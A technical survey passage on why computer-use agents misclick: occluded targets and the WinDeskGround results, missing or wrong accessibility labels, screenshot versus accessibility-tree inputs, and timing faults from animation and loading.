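Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether partly covered elements can be clicked. The list of properties states that an element cannot be clicked if another window completely or partially obscures it. Microsoft's *AutomationElement.GetClickablePoint Method* says only that a partly obscured element "might not be clickable", and the code supports this second version.

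Browser automation tools usually take a simpler approach. WebDriver, the standard set of commands for controlling a browser, tests only the centre of the part of an element that lies within the visible page. According to a change recorded in Mozilla's bug tracker, the browser should return the error "element click intercepted" if another element obscures that point. If a cookie notice covered the same 60% of a Save button on a web page, the click would fail even though the button's left edge is free. This is inconvenient, but the harness receives an error showing that something is in the way. In another bug report, barancev complained about this error and wanted the driver to click the topmost element, as the released version of Firefox still did, but the error is safer for an agent that chose the element underneath.

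WebDriver's test checks only elements of the page, so it doesn't detect a chat window in front of the browser. That window doesn't block WebDriver's clicks, because WebDriver delivers them inside the browser. But if a harness reads positions from the page and clicks through the operating system, its clicks could land on the chat window, so it should run its hit test across the whole desktop.

The task is harder for an agent with only a screenshot. If the word "Save" is 36 pixels wide and centred on the button, it begins at x = 742, and the exposed strip contains only the first 6 pixels of the S. The model has to recognise the button from that fragment, perhaps with help from the Cancel button beside it, and then click the exposed strip instead of the centre. The visible ratio measures area, so it doesn't show how much of the label is readable. A menu item that is also 40% visible might show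 its whole name, because menu text starts at the left.

### WinDeskGround

*WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) measured how well models find partly covered targets. The researchers captured 585 windows of real Windows programs, including Word, Chrome, Discord and PowerShell. One program detected the controls in each window, and a larger vision model described selected ones, producing 1,356 instruction-target pairs. To make a test scene, the software pastes a target window onto a 2560 × 1440 desktop background and adds other windows so that a chosen share of the target stays visible. It then measures the visible share again from the finished image.

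They tested five open models built to locate interface elements: SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI-G1. The last three are stronger than the first two. Wang and colleagues tested UI-TARS-1.5, among other models, on zoomed-out pages.

In one set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues changed one factor at a time. With two windows on the screen, they reduced the visible portion of the target from 100% to 30%. The three stronger models scored above 75% when the target was fully visible and below 20% when 30% to 50% of it was visible. Increasing the number of windows to 12 had little effect on these models as long as nothing covered the target. Their scores stayed between about 70% and 80%.

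Adding windows with similar controls also had little effect, but this test was mild because the software placed those windows behind the target. In a separate example, given an instruction to click a thumbs-up icon in the foreground, UGround selected an identical one in the background.

The second set of experiments raised all three factors together across five levels of difficulty. The researchers do not report an exact figure for every model at every level.

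| Level | Windows | Visible ratio | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single window | 1 | 100% | UGround, UI-TARS and InfiGUI above 80%; OS-Atlas about 55%; SeeClick about 25% |
| L1 | 2–4 | 100% | No exact figure |
| L2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | InfiGUI 61.6%; UI-TARS 59.8% |
| L3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | InfiGUI 44.9%; UGround 42.6%; UI-TARS 40.2%; OS-Atlas 28.1%; SeeClick 4.5% |
| L4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | InfiGUI 21.4%, the best of the five |
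| L5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | UI-TARS and InfiGUI about 10–11%; UGround 7.1% |

Accuracy falls well before most of the target is hidden. At L3, at least 70% of the target is visible, but the best model still misses more than half the time. The combination of factors probably matters, since a model that can't read the covered target has more complete alternatives to choose from. Zhao and colleagues describe a case where a window partly covered a "Paste" option. Its text was still partly legible, but UGround picked a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere. They interpret this as a bias towards complete shapes. This could plausibly explain the fall in accuracy, but they give only one example and don't report what share of the errors involved lookalikes.

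The results by type of program are less informative than they look. At L3, InfiGUI scored 28.6% on advanced tools such as PowerShell, twice what UGround and UI-TARS each scored. Those percentages would fit a group of only 21 items, with six correct answers for InfiGUI and three for each of the others.

### Faulty items and generous scoring

Covering part of a target can make a test item faulty as well as harder. Zhao and colleagues had people check the items at each level. From L1 to L5, the share with an accurate target rectangle fell from 99.0% to 79.6%, the share with a clickable target fell from 99.2% to 83.0%, and the share with more than one valid target rose from 4.6% to 15.4%. Some errors at L5 therefore come from faulty test items.

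These three faults can't explain most of the decline, however. In the worst case, where no L5 item had more than one of them, about 47% of the items would still be sound. A model with 11% overall accuracy would then have answered only about 23% of the sound items correctly, even if all its correct answers came from them. The single-factor test also points to occlusion, since accuracy in that test collapsed with only two windows on the screen.

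The scoring affects the results in the other direction. The published formula counts a prediction as correct if it falls anywhere inside the target's rectangle, even on a covered part. A model that answered (760, 420) for the Save button above would get credit, though a real click there would go to the chat window. The scores therefore measure whether the model located the target, and the share of clicks that would work may be lower still. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many correct answers fell on covered areas, so the size of the difference is unknown.

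It is less clear how well the results apply to agents in actual use. Zhao and colleagues placed real windows in artificial arrangements, some of which would be unusual on a live desktop. An open pop-up menu, for instance, normally appears above other windows and closes when the user clicks elsewhere, so another window would seldom cover an item in it. The researchers asked vision-language models to judge realism, and the average score was 86.7%, but the models may not notice this kind of inconsistency. The researchers also say that their ranges for window count and overlap do not match real-world frequencies. The 20% figure therefore doesn't measure how often office automation fails.

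WinDeskGround also uses still images and allows a model one answer for each, so a model can't move a chat window that hides half a button, as a person would. It gives no human score for the same images, so it doesn't show how much a careful observer could work out from the visible part. Its results are good evidence that these five models recognise covered targets poorly, but not evidence about the larger commercial models, which the researchers did not test, or about an agent that can rearrange the screen.

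### Ways to uncover a target

The most direct remedy is to raise the target's window to the front of the stacking order. The harness can ask the operating system to do this, or the agent can click the program's icon in the taskbar or dock. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which uses image generators to simulate interfaces for agents, includes a planning instruction that if a foreground window hides the target, the plan must first minimise, move or switch that window, and may use the target only once it is visible.

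Raising a window uncovers a target only if a different window is covering it. A cookie notice on the same page comes forward with the page, and a window set to stay on top stays in front. Microsoft Windows also limits which programs may bring a window to the front, so the request can fail. Even when it succeeds, it moves the keyboard focus and may close an open menu or cover something else the agent needs. Clicking an exposed part of the window to raise it can press a control, so clicking an empty part of the title bar is safer.

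The agent can instead close or move the obstruction. Closing is easier for current models. Kim, Son and Oh (2026), in *IGG*, built web applications resembling programs such as Gmail and Figma and hid the targets in various ways. GPT-5.5 clicked the target in 98.1% of tasks where it could dismiss the cover, but in only 40.0% of those where it had to drag or resize it. Three open models of seven or eight billion parameters each completed one of the 60 dragging tasks (1.7%). Qwen3-VL, one of the three, did not drag anything in the 59 it failed.

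Qwen3-VL struggled mainly with carrying out the uncovering action. It reached the target in 30.8% of all 601 tasks, which also include targets hidden by scrolling, collapsed panels and delays. That rose to 33.9% when the researchers told it which kind of action to use, and to 81.9% when they performed the action for it. A developer may therefore get better results by having the harness move windows through operating system commands than by asking a small model to drag them. *IGG* does not test this directly, because its covers are elements within a web page and not separate desktop windows.

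Closing a dialog or dragging a window out of the way can have side effects. A dialog may contain a question that the agent should answer, and pressing its close button can discard work or refuse permission. Dragging a window is usually harmless, but the drag must start on an exposed part of the title bar, and the window may end up over the next target.

An element action can avoid the obstruction by invoking the control's own press command instead of sending a mouse click. On Windows, many controls offer this command through the accessibility interface. Microsoft recommends these commands over clicking a calculated point, and notes that a control may not respond even to a click at a point reported as clickable. The harness could press the Save button this way without moving the chat window or taking focus from it.

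This works only if the application supports the command. Custom-drawn controls often don't support it, and some web pages respond only to the mouse events of an ordinary click.

An agent that uses the press command instead of the pointer can also miss a warning that covers the button. For example, a message may cover the Save button because another person has changed the file. Many applications disable the controls behind such a message, so the press command correctly fails. If an application only draws the message over the page and leaves the button enabled, the command may overwrite the other person's changes. A harness can reduce this risk by first checking what is covering the button. An unrelated chat window is safe to ignore, but the agent should read a message from the same application before it presses anything underneath.

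## Missing accessibility labels and incomplete interface data

An agent that presses a button through the accessibility tree must first find the button there, but the tree may have no entry for it, or an entry with a missing or wrong name. A screenshot avoids these problems, but it lacks the exact text, states and positions that a good tree contains. Researchers disagree about which an agent should rely on, and the answer depends partly on how often the tree is wrong.

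### How a control gets an entry and a name

Most developers build interfaces from a toolkit, a library of ready-made buttons, menus and text fields. These controls come with code that describes them to the operating system, so they appear in the accessibility tree without extra work. A developer who draws a button from scratch has to write that code too.

| Platform | What creates the entry | Usual source of the name | How a developer names an icon |
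|---|---|---|---|
| Web | The browser, from the DOM | Text inside the control, or an attached label | `aria-label` or alternative text |
| Windows | The control's code for UI Automation, Microsoft's accessibility interface | Visible text, or a nearby label | `AutomationProperties.Name`, in several Microsoft toolkits |
| macOS | The control, through Apple's `NSAccessibility` protocol | Its title, or a text element linked to it | An accessibility label |
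| Linux | The toolkit, usually GTK or Qt, through the shared interface AT-SPI | Visible text, or an element linked as its label | An accessible name or label |
| Android | Each view, through an accessibility node | Visible text | A content description |

Platforms expose the names of controls differently, which can cause errors in a harness that supports several platforms. On a Mac, the accessibility label of an icon button appears in the accessibility tree as its description, and its title stays empty, so a harness that reads only titles will find no name even though the developer supplied one. In older Windows programs, a text field often takes its name from the text label just before it in the window's internal order of controls. If that order is wrong, the "Amount" field can get the name "Date".

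For web pages, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets out the rules in its standard *Accessible Name and Description Computation*. In simplified form, the browser tries these sources for a button and stops at the first that produces text:

1. other elements that the button's `aria-labelledby` attribute points to
2. the button's `aria-label` attribute
3. a `<label>` element attached to the button
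4. the text inside the button, including alternative text for any image there
5. the `title` attribute, which browsers show as a tooltip

If a delete button contains only a drawing of a bin, with no attributes or text, every step fails and its name is empty. If the developer adds `title="Delete"`, the fifth step names the button "Delete". If somebody later copies `aria-label="Edit"` from a neighbouring button, the second step overrides the fifth and the name becomes "Edit". The browser then normally exposes the unused title as the button's description, so a harness that reads both names and descriptions may notice the conflict.

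The text inside a text field is its value, not its name. If the field has no other name, the browser can use the placeholder, the grey hint that disappears when the user types.

### Four labelling failures

A delete button with no name produces an entry such as `button "" [ref_12]`. The harness can press `ref_12`, but the entry doesn't show what the button does. Blind users have long had the same problem. In Apple's *Screen Recognition* (2021), screen-reader users who had rated certain apps unusable said it was frustrating to know that a control existed but not what it was for. An agent can sometimes infer the button's purpose from neighbouring entries, or it can look at the icon in a screenshot.

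Some software deletes interface elements that have no name. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected interface data to train open agents, cleaned its macOS accessibility trees by removing nodes whose text, description and value were all empty or only punctuation. This reduces clutter but would also remove an unlabeled delete button.

A misleading name is more dangerous than a missing one because it gives the agent no reason to look further. If the tree lists the bin button as "Edit", an agent that wants to edit an invoice will choose it, and the harness will correctly press it. Roles can also mislead. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tree for the macOS version of GitHub Desktop presents some buttons as static text. A harness that keeps only interactive elements would leave those buttons out.

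Several controls can share a name that is accurate for each of them. If a list has an "Edit" button beside each of three customers, the tree contains three buttons called "Edit", and the agent needs the row to tell them apart. *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes a similar problem with links whose names follow the W3C rules but make no sense without the surrounding text. A nested tree keeps each button connected to its row, but a flat list of buttons doesn't unless the harness adds the row's text or position. The developer can fix the page by pointing `aria-labelledby` at both the button and the customer's name, which gives a name such as "Edit Maria Lopez". Playwright raises an error if a command to click "Edit" matches all three buttons, which is safer than clicking the first.

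An accessibility tree can also list one control twice. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a tree that lists a single "Read more" link once as a link and once as static text, at almost the same position. An agent that counts matches could conclude that the page has two such links.

An agent that relies on the accessibility tree cannot select an element that is missing from it altogether. A canvas on a web page usually has one entry in the tree, however many shapes and buttons the page draws on it, because the browser keeps only the finished pixels. HTML lets developers put equivalent controls inside the canvas element for screen readers, but they have to build those controls separately and keep them up to date.

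A remote desktop also appears as a single image. The remote computer has its own accessibility tree, but the connection doesn't transmit it. A developer who can run the harness on the remote computer can read that tree directly. According to *ScaleCUA*, even several built-in macOS utilities, most notably System Settings, draw controls that have no entries in the tree.

### Trees that are unfinished, partial or out of date

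Building an accessibility tree takes time and memory, so some programs don't build one until assistive software requests it. Chrome works this way, as do programs made with Electron, a toolkit that packages web pages as desktop applications. A harness that reads such a window for the first time may find the title bar and almost nothing below it, even though the application supports accessibility. The harness should request the tree using the method the program supports, then wait and read the window again. On a Mac, for example, it can set the `AXManualAccessibility` attribute on an Electron program.

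The accessibility tree may also omit most of a long list. A table of 5,000 invoices may have entries for only the 30 rows on the screen, because the program creates rows as the user scrolls. If an agent searches the tree for invoice 4117 and finds nothing, the invoice may still exist, and the agent has to scroll or use the application's search box to check. An agent that counts the entries will report 30 invoices. Some programs supply the true total, which web developers can declare with the attribute `aria-rowcount`.

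Many programs also reuse a few row objects as the list scrolls. The agent may hold a reference to the "Edit" button beside Maria Lopez, but after a scroll that object may sit beside another customer. The reference still works, so the harness gets no error.

Entries in the accessibility tree can also lag behind the display. Programs announce changes to the tree as separate events, and a harness may keep its own copy to avoid reading thousands of elements each time. Muryn and colleagues describe elements that stay in the tree after they disappear from the screen, elements behind a pop-up that are still marked as visible, and rectangles that no longer match the layout. *Tactile* (2026), a system that combines accessibility data with text recognition and images, reports that some controls list actions that do not reliably change anything. A harness that invokes such an action may get a normal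 reply even though the document has not changed.

### How common the gaps are

WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, runs the largest survey of web pages. Each year it tests the home pages of the million most popular websites with an automated checker called WAVE. WAVE examines the DOM after scripts and styles have run, and a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible (WebAIM, 2025). Wissiak summarises the newest figures, for 2026, in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*.

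*Unblind Your Apps* (2020) examined Android apps from Google's store. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured labels in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train agents. For the Mac, Muryn and colleagues had people compare each application's accessibility tree with its screen.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
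| WebAIM's 2026 survey, from Wissiak | Home pages of the top million sites | Pages with at least one unlabelled form field, empty link or empty button | 51%, 46.3% and 30.6% respectively |
| *Unblind Your Apps* | 10,408 Android apps | Apps with at least one unlabelled image button | More than 77% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 66,261 Android screens from 2017 | Tappable graphics without text that had a description | 33.2% |
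| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 49,822 Android screens from 2024 | Tappable graphics without text that had a description | 62.8% |
| Muryn and colleagues | 99 popular Mac applications | Applications with a complete, correctly positioned and grouped tree | 36.4% |
| Muryn and colleagues | 452 random Mac applications | Applications with a complete, correctly positioned and grouped tree | 29.4% |

WebAIM's 30.6% figure is the share of home pages with at least one empty button, not the chance that a given button has no name. A page with one empty button among forty counts the same as a page with forty empty buttons. In the 2025 edition, 48.2% of home pages had at least one unlabelled form field, while 34.2% of all form fields lacked a proper label. Home pages are also an imperfect guide to the forms and tables behind a login, where much office automation takes place.

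The web does not seem to be improving. The shares of pages with unlabelled fields, empty links and empty buttons all rose slightly between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected errors of all kinds per page, up from 51. ARIA attribute use grew by 27% in the same year, according to Matthias Ott's *this still not for everyone*. More ARIA can mean more labels, but it also gives developers more chances to replace correct visible text with a wrong label, because `aria-label` overrides that text.

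The two Android collections differ by almost 30 points, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn against reading this as progress over time. The older collection, Rico, came from a broad crawl of free apps. The newer one, AndroidControl, uses apps chosen so that people could demonstrate tasks in them, and those apps are probably better maintained. The collections also differ in capture method and Android version.

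Text fields and other input controls, such as checkboxes and switches, were the least likely to have descriptions in both collections, at 2.2% and 27.2%. Counting hint text as a name raises the second figure only to 31.0%. This is a serious gap for an agent that fills in forms, although the screen often shows a label beside the field even when the tree doesn't connect the two.

An agent tested on AndroidControl's demonstrations probably encounters better-labelled targets than it would in ordinary use. Among tappable graphics without text, those that people touched during the demonstrations had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the others on the screens they visited. Most of this gap came from which screens they visited, and about 3.5 points came from which element they chose on a given screen.

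An Android app's popularity is a poor guide to how well it is labelled. *Unblind Your Apps* found that widely installed apps did no better than others, and in the Rico dataset, apps rated above 4.5 had slightly fewer descriptions than apps rated below 3.5. On the Mac, popular applications did better. Muryn and colleagues found no usable accessibility tree in 17.7% of them, compared with 32.7% of their random sample, although their paper's introduction gives the second figure as 40%.

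The Mac figures also overstate accessibility support, as Muryn and colleagues acknowledge. Their graders checked whether elements were present, correctly placed and sensibly grouped, but ignored their descriptions, so an application whose buttons all lacked names could count as fully supported. There is even less evidence for Windows. Hui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WinSpot*, state that many Windows applications lack structured accessibility trees, but give no count.

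### Why automated checks miss wrong names

A checker can find a missing name by testing for an empty string, but finding a wrong name requires information about what the control does. If a bin button is named "Edit", the name is valid, and nothing in the accessibility tree shows that the button deletes things.

Checkers can catch some bad names by matching them against a list of suspicious words. WebAIM's 2026 survey found that 10.8% of images with alternative text had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image" or a file name, and that 15.2% of pages had ambiguous link text such as "click here". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found placeholders in 10.25% of Rico's descriptions and 1.95% of AndroidControl's. Such a list can't include names like "Edit", which are correct on some buttons, so it misses them when they are on the wrong control.

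A vision model could compare each icon with its name, but current results suggest that it would flag many correct names as wrong. Muryn and colleagues trained a model to describe Mac icons, and GPT-4 judged 76% of its descriptions to match the correct meaning. If a program had 1,000 icon buttons and 20 had wrong names, a checker with that accuracy would misread about 235 of the other 980. Even if it caught all 20 wrong names, more than nine out of ten warnings would be false. A better model would give fewer false warnings, but a person would still have to press a doubtful button in a test copy of the program to be sure what it does.

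An element missing from the accessibility tree is harder to detect than a missing name because there is no entry to test. Muryn and colleagues needed people to find the missing elements by looking at each application's window with the tree's rectangles drawn over it.

### Pixels, accessibility data or both

The main argument for using screenshots alone is that every program with a display has pixels. An agent trained on screenshots doesn't need separate adapters for Windows, Linux and Android, and it can operate a canvas or a remote desktop. *MMBench-GUI* uses only screenshots for its tests because accessibility trees vary between platforms, contain noise and can be too long for a model's input.

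Structured data is most useful where a screenshot is ambiguous. The accessibility tree gives the exact spelling of a file name, shows whether a button is enabled, and supplies a rectangle that the model doesn't have to estimate. It also lets a program act on an element directly. The figures above suggest that a developer can't assume every application provides these advantages.

Early agents did much better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots. OSWorld (Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested both on 369 tasks in real desktop applications. GPT-4 completed about 12% of the tasks when given the tree as text. GPT-4V, the version that could read images, completed about 5% from screenshots and about 12% when given both. People completed about 72%. The models were poor at giving exact coordinates, so the tree probably helped mainly by providing the locations to click. Current models are much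 better at this, and the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

Takeshita and colleagues repeated part of it in 2026 with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They gave the agent two attempts of up to 15 steps at each of 358 OSWorld tasks and counted a task as solved if either attempt succeeded.

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
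| Screenshot | 25 | 7.0% |
| Accessibility tree as a flat list | 56 | 15.6% |
| Lines of the tree chosen by a second model | 54 | 15.1% |
| Compressed tree | 74 | 20.7% |

A11y-Compressor, the program that produced the compressed tree, works in three stages. It first separates dialogs from the elements behind them. An ordinary tree lists both together, even when a dialog blocks the elements behind it. The program then merges duplicates, shortens long passages and replaces each element's top left corner with its centre, so that the model doesn't have to calculate where to click. Finally, it groups elements into regions such as a menu or the main content. These stages reduced the average input from 8,757 tokens to 1,910.

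No stage beat the flat list when used alone. Removing duplicates and clutter matched the flat list's 15.6%, and the other two stages scored 13.4%. This suggests that a shorter tree isn't enough by itself, and that the model benefits from also knowing which elements are in front and which belong together.

The improvement is modest and uneven. The compressed tree solved 18 more tasks than the flat list, and eight of these were in two programs, LibreOffice Writer and the email client Thunderbird. There was no gain on tasks that involved several applications. Takeshita and colleagues wrote their compression rules after studying 145 screens from the same kinds of application as the test tasks, though not from the tasks themselves. The rules may therefore work less well on other kinds of software.

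Unconverted coordinates may be another cause of the low score for screenshots. In Takeshita and colleagues' published example, the screenshot agent tries to press "Confirm My Choices" in a privacy dialog but misses by clicking (520, 828). The agent with the compressed tree succeeds in the same dialog by clicking (995, 900). Qwen3-VL normally gives positions on a grid numbered from 0 to 1000. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, which fits the other coordinates in the paper, (520, 828) on that grid converts to (998, 894), almost the same point as the successful click. The model may have found the button, and the harness may have failed to convert its answer. One example can't show how many of the failures had this cause, but it makes the 7.0% score weak evidence against screenshots.

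Pixel-based models' scores vary widely between tests. In *UI-Vision*, Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested models on 83 desktop programs, and the best located 25.5% of the elements. In *WinSpot*, the best model clicked the right place 44.2% of the time. *MMBench-GUI* reports 84.6% for GTA1-72B, a larger version of one of the models in the zoom experiment. These tests use different screens and instructions, so the differences between their scores don't measure progress. Within *MMBench-GUI*, GTA1-72B scored 96.4% on Android when the instruction described the target's appearance, but 54.6% on Linux when it described only the target's purpose. A model that does well on phones may still struggle with a desktop program.

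Software can also build a missing accessibility tree from the screenshot. Screen2AX detects elements, describes their icons and arranges them in a hierarchy. Muryn and colleagues report that agents performed 2.2 times as well with its trees as with the native macOS ones. However, if about a quarter of the generated icon descriptions are wrong, some unnamed buttons will get misleading names, so a harness should record which names came from the application and which from a vision model.

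For most desktop work, combining the accessibility tree with the screen image seems the best default. *ScaleCUA* does this for macOS system panels, adding a visual detector to find controls missing from the tree. Reading both sources takes more processing and is unnecessary for a web form whose fields all have clear names. A developer automating one known program can compare its tree with its screen to decide which sources to use.

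### When the two sources disagree

A harness that reads both the accessibility tree and the screenshot should choose between them according to what it needs to know. The tree is usually more reliable for exact text, for whether a control is enabled, and for telling a real button from a picture of one. The screenshot is more reliable for what is in front and what an icon looks like. *Tactile* lists stronger consistency checks between accessibility data, recognised text and images as future work.

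Differences between the accessibility tree and the screenshot often indicate the cause of the problem. If the tree lists a Save button but the screenshot shows something else at its position, another window may cover the button or the entry may be out of date. The harness can usually distinguish these cases with a hit test and a second reading of the tree. If the screenshot shows a button that the tree lacks, the program may not have finished building its tree. The harness can read the tree again and, if the button is still absent, send a coordinate action. If every element is displaced, the harness probably has a coordinate conversion error, and no click is safe until the developer corrects it.

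A conflict over what a button does is harder to resolve, such as when the tree names it "Edit" but the screenshot shows a bin. The agent can check the button's description in the tree or hold the pointer over it to see its tooltip, which in the earlier example would read "Delete". If neither is conclusive, the agent should assume the more harmful meaning and ask the user before pressing, even if the model is confident in its reading of the icon, because a mistake could delete an invoice.

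Agreement between the accessibility tree and the screenshot provides limited assurance, especially if one was derived from the other. A tree that Screen2AX builds from a screenshot will contain any mistake the vision model made in interpreting the image. Even a native tree isn't fully independent of the display, because the application produces both. If an editor marks a document as saved before the server has stored it, the tree and the screenshot will show the same error.

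Even if the screenshot and the accessibility tree agree, both can be out of date when the harness captures them at the same moment and the interface changes before the click.

Checking a second source doesn't help when the interface changes between the reading and the click. As a hypothetical example, if each source misidentifies the target 5% of the time, independently of the other, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, so requiring them to agree removes most recognition errors. But if the interface also changes before the click 3% of the time, that 3% stays the same, because both readings were taken before the change.

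## Animation, loading and messages that disappear

If the harness takes a screenshot during a transition, the image shows a temporary state, such as a menu still sliding down the screen or a table whose rows have not loaded. Such a screenshot can be misleading from the moment it is taken, unlike a stale one, which was correct at first.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act on premature screenshots, taken while the screen is still moving. They ran an agent using Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld, with the test's standard pauses. The agent acted on a premature screenshot in 9.6% of steps, but this counts movement anywhere on the screen, including places that didn't matter to the task. The area around the target changed between the screenshot and the action in only 1.2%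 of the actions aimed at a particular point. If these changes were independent, a task with 30 such actions would have about a 30% chance of including at least one such change.

### Moving elements and unfinished pages

Suppose a menu slides down the screen, and the item the agent wants moves 300 pixels at constant speed in 250 milliseconds. A screenshot taken at 100 milliseconds shows the item after it has moved 120 pixels, when it is still 180 pixels above its final position. The model takes seconds to answer, so the menu has stopped by the time the agent clicks where the screenshot showed the item. If the rows are 36 pixels high, the agent clicks the item five rows above the right one.

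Many animations slow down towards the end. On one common curve, the remaining distance is proportional to the cube of the remaining time, so at the same moment the item would still be 65 pixels, or nearly two rows, short of its final position.

The half-second wait in Anthropic's sample code is long enough for this animation if the animation starts at the click. But if the menu first takes 400 milliseconds to fetch its contents, the code takes the screenshot only 100 milliseconds into the animation.

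The accessibility tree and the screenshot can give different positions for an element during an animation. On a Mac, the system's animation software typically stores an element's final position when the movement starts and draws the intermediate frames separately. A tree built from the stored position places the element at its destination while the screenshot still shows it 180 pixels short. The tree's position is the better one to use for a click, because the click will arrive after the movement ends. The screenshot can also show the final position while the tree gives an earlier one, either because the harness reads the tree at 100 milliseconds and takes the screenshot at 300, or because the browser has drawn a change but not yet updated the tree.

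When a screenshot and the interface's structural data conflict, models often trust the wrong one. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four vendors on 735 questions about the state of an interface. In 225 of these, the screenshot and structural data came from live websites and disagreed without any editing. The models were almost always right when they had only the screenshot. When they also received outdated structural data from the live pages, they followed it in 88% of cases at worst.

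Loading pages often show placeholders, such as grey blocks where text and pictures will go, which are fairly easy to recognise. An empty table is harder to interpret, because a page that hasn't loaded its invoices yet can look the same as a page with no invoices to show. An agent that looks for invoice 4117 before the invoices load may report that the invoice doesn't exist.

A partial update can be even more convincing. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (Romano, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a bar chart whose axis changed to a new scale before its bars did, so the bars briefly showed the wrong values. An agent that read the chart at that moment would copy the wrong numbers, with no visible sign that it should wait.

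In a late layout shift, new content loads into a page that already looks complete and moves what is there. For example, an advertisement 90 pixels high may load above a form and push the Save button down by that distance. Web developers can prevent this by reserving the space, but the agent can't tell from a screenshot whether they did.

Other elements, such as spinners, videos, rotating advertisements and blinking text cursors, keep changing whether or not the page is ready, so the harness never gets a completely still screen.

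### Messages between captures

A message such as "Couldn't save" may appear for a few seconds and leave no trace. Suppose it stays for 4 seconds and the harness captures the screen every 6.5 seconds, which is about the average delay between observing and acting that Su and colleagues cite for OSWorld. If the message is equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle, the harness has a 4 ÷ 6.5, or about 62%, chance of capturing it, so the agent would miss about 38% of such messages. Capturing the screen at least every 4 seconds would catch them all.

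This calculation suits messages unrelated to the agent's own actions, such as a new-email notification. A message triggered by the agent's click tends to appear at the same point in each cycle, so the agent may see it every time or never. For example, if the harness captures the screen half a second after the click and again 6.5 seconds later, it will always miss a confirmation that takes one second to appear and stays for four.

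A harness can recover some messages without a screenshot. If a web developer has marked a message as a live region, the browser announces its text to screen readers, and the harness can record the same announcement. Watching for new windows is less dependable. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) notes that notification banners on the GNOME desktop for Linux appear in screenshots but not in the system's list of windows.

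### Timing faults in interface tests

Software testers have studied these problems for longer because they cause flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. Romano and colleagues examined 235 flaky interface tests from 62 web and Android projects and traced 106 of them (45%) to badly timed waits. In 61 of these, the test acted before part of the interface had finished drawing. Animation timing caused 26, and data still arriving over the network caused 19. One test waited until a button was displayed, then clicked it while a dialog's dark background could still be covering it.

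Badly timed waits also make tests of other kinds of software unreliable. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) reviews two studies that rank them among the most common causes of flaky tests, one of 201 fixes in open-source projects and the other of 200 flaky tests at Mozilla.

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found different results in a newer sample of 86 flaky tests written for Playwright or Cypress, another browser-testing tool. Only 36 had a cause that could be identified from the test code and logs. The most common identified cause was an unstable network or outside service, which accounted for 27% of all 86 tests. Both tools wait for elements automatically, which may have removed many of the simpler timing faults. The older studies also relied heavily on faults that developers had already diagnosed and fixed, which favours causes that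 are easy to identify.

Timing faults can be hard to reproduce. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026) describes an interface test whose result depended on differences of less than a second in an animation's timing. The test's developers replaced a single tap with a limited number of retries that depended on what the screen showed. Retrying a tap is fine for opening a menu but would be risky for sending a payment.

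These studies are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often agents fail. A test script may click within milliseconds of finding a button, so it often acts during an animation. An agent usually clicks after the animation has finished, but it may have chosen where to click from a screenshot taken while it was still running.

### Fixed delays, conditions and still screens

The simplest fix is a fixed delay after each action, but no single length suits every step. Su and colleagues found delays from 0 to 10 seconds in the agent scripts published with OSWorld. In their own runs, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, but the slowest 1% of steps took 15.8 seconds or more. A 15.8-second delay would be long enough for nearly every step but would waste more than 14 seconds on a typical one.

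Lengthening a short delay has limited benefit. *Efficiency Matters* (2022) tested Droidbot, a program that explores Android apps automatically, with pauses of 200 to 1,000 milliseconds between actions. The share of partly drawn screens fell from 17% at the shortest pause to 8% at the longest, but Droidbot generally explored less of each app as the pauses grew.

Some developers let the model decide whether to wait. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reproduces the instructions for EvoCUA-32B, an open model, which tell it to wait and take another screenshot if a program doesn't open. This requires another model call, and it works only if the model detects that something is missing.

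A harness can instead wait until a stated condition holds, such as invoice 4117 appearing on the screen. It continues as soon as that happens, whether it takes 0.3 seconds or 12. However, somebody has to specify the condition in advance, and if the application shows an error, the harness will wait until its time limit unless the error message was included as an alternative condition.

A test also has to wait for the right condition. *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023) collected 49 web tests with faulty waits. The unreliable step was a wait for a page element in 34 of them and a wait for a fixed time in the other 15. The test that clicked through a dialog's background had the same problem because it waited for the button to be displayed when it needed the button to be clickable.

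Waiting until the display stops changing requires no knowledge of the application. The harness compares successive captures and continues once they have matched for, say, half a second. A spinner or video keeps the captures from ever matching, so the harness waits until its time limit even if the Save button has been ready the whole time.

Ignoring small changes only partly solves the problem. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* uses a threshold of 0.2% of the pixels to detect unexpected changes before a click. On a clean Ubuntu desktop, a blinking cursor, a clock and other background activity altered 0.05% per second. A waiting rule with the same threshold would ignore a spinner 32 pixels square, which covers 0.05% of a 1920 × 1080 display, and would therefore treat a page that is still loading as finished. A video of 640 × 360 pixels covers 11% of the display, so the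 rule would still keep waiting while it played. The harness could exclude the video's rectangle from the comparison, but only if it could identify the video as irrelevant.

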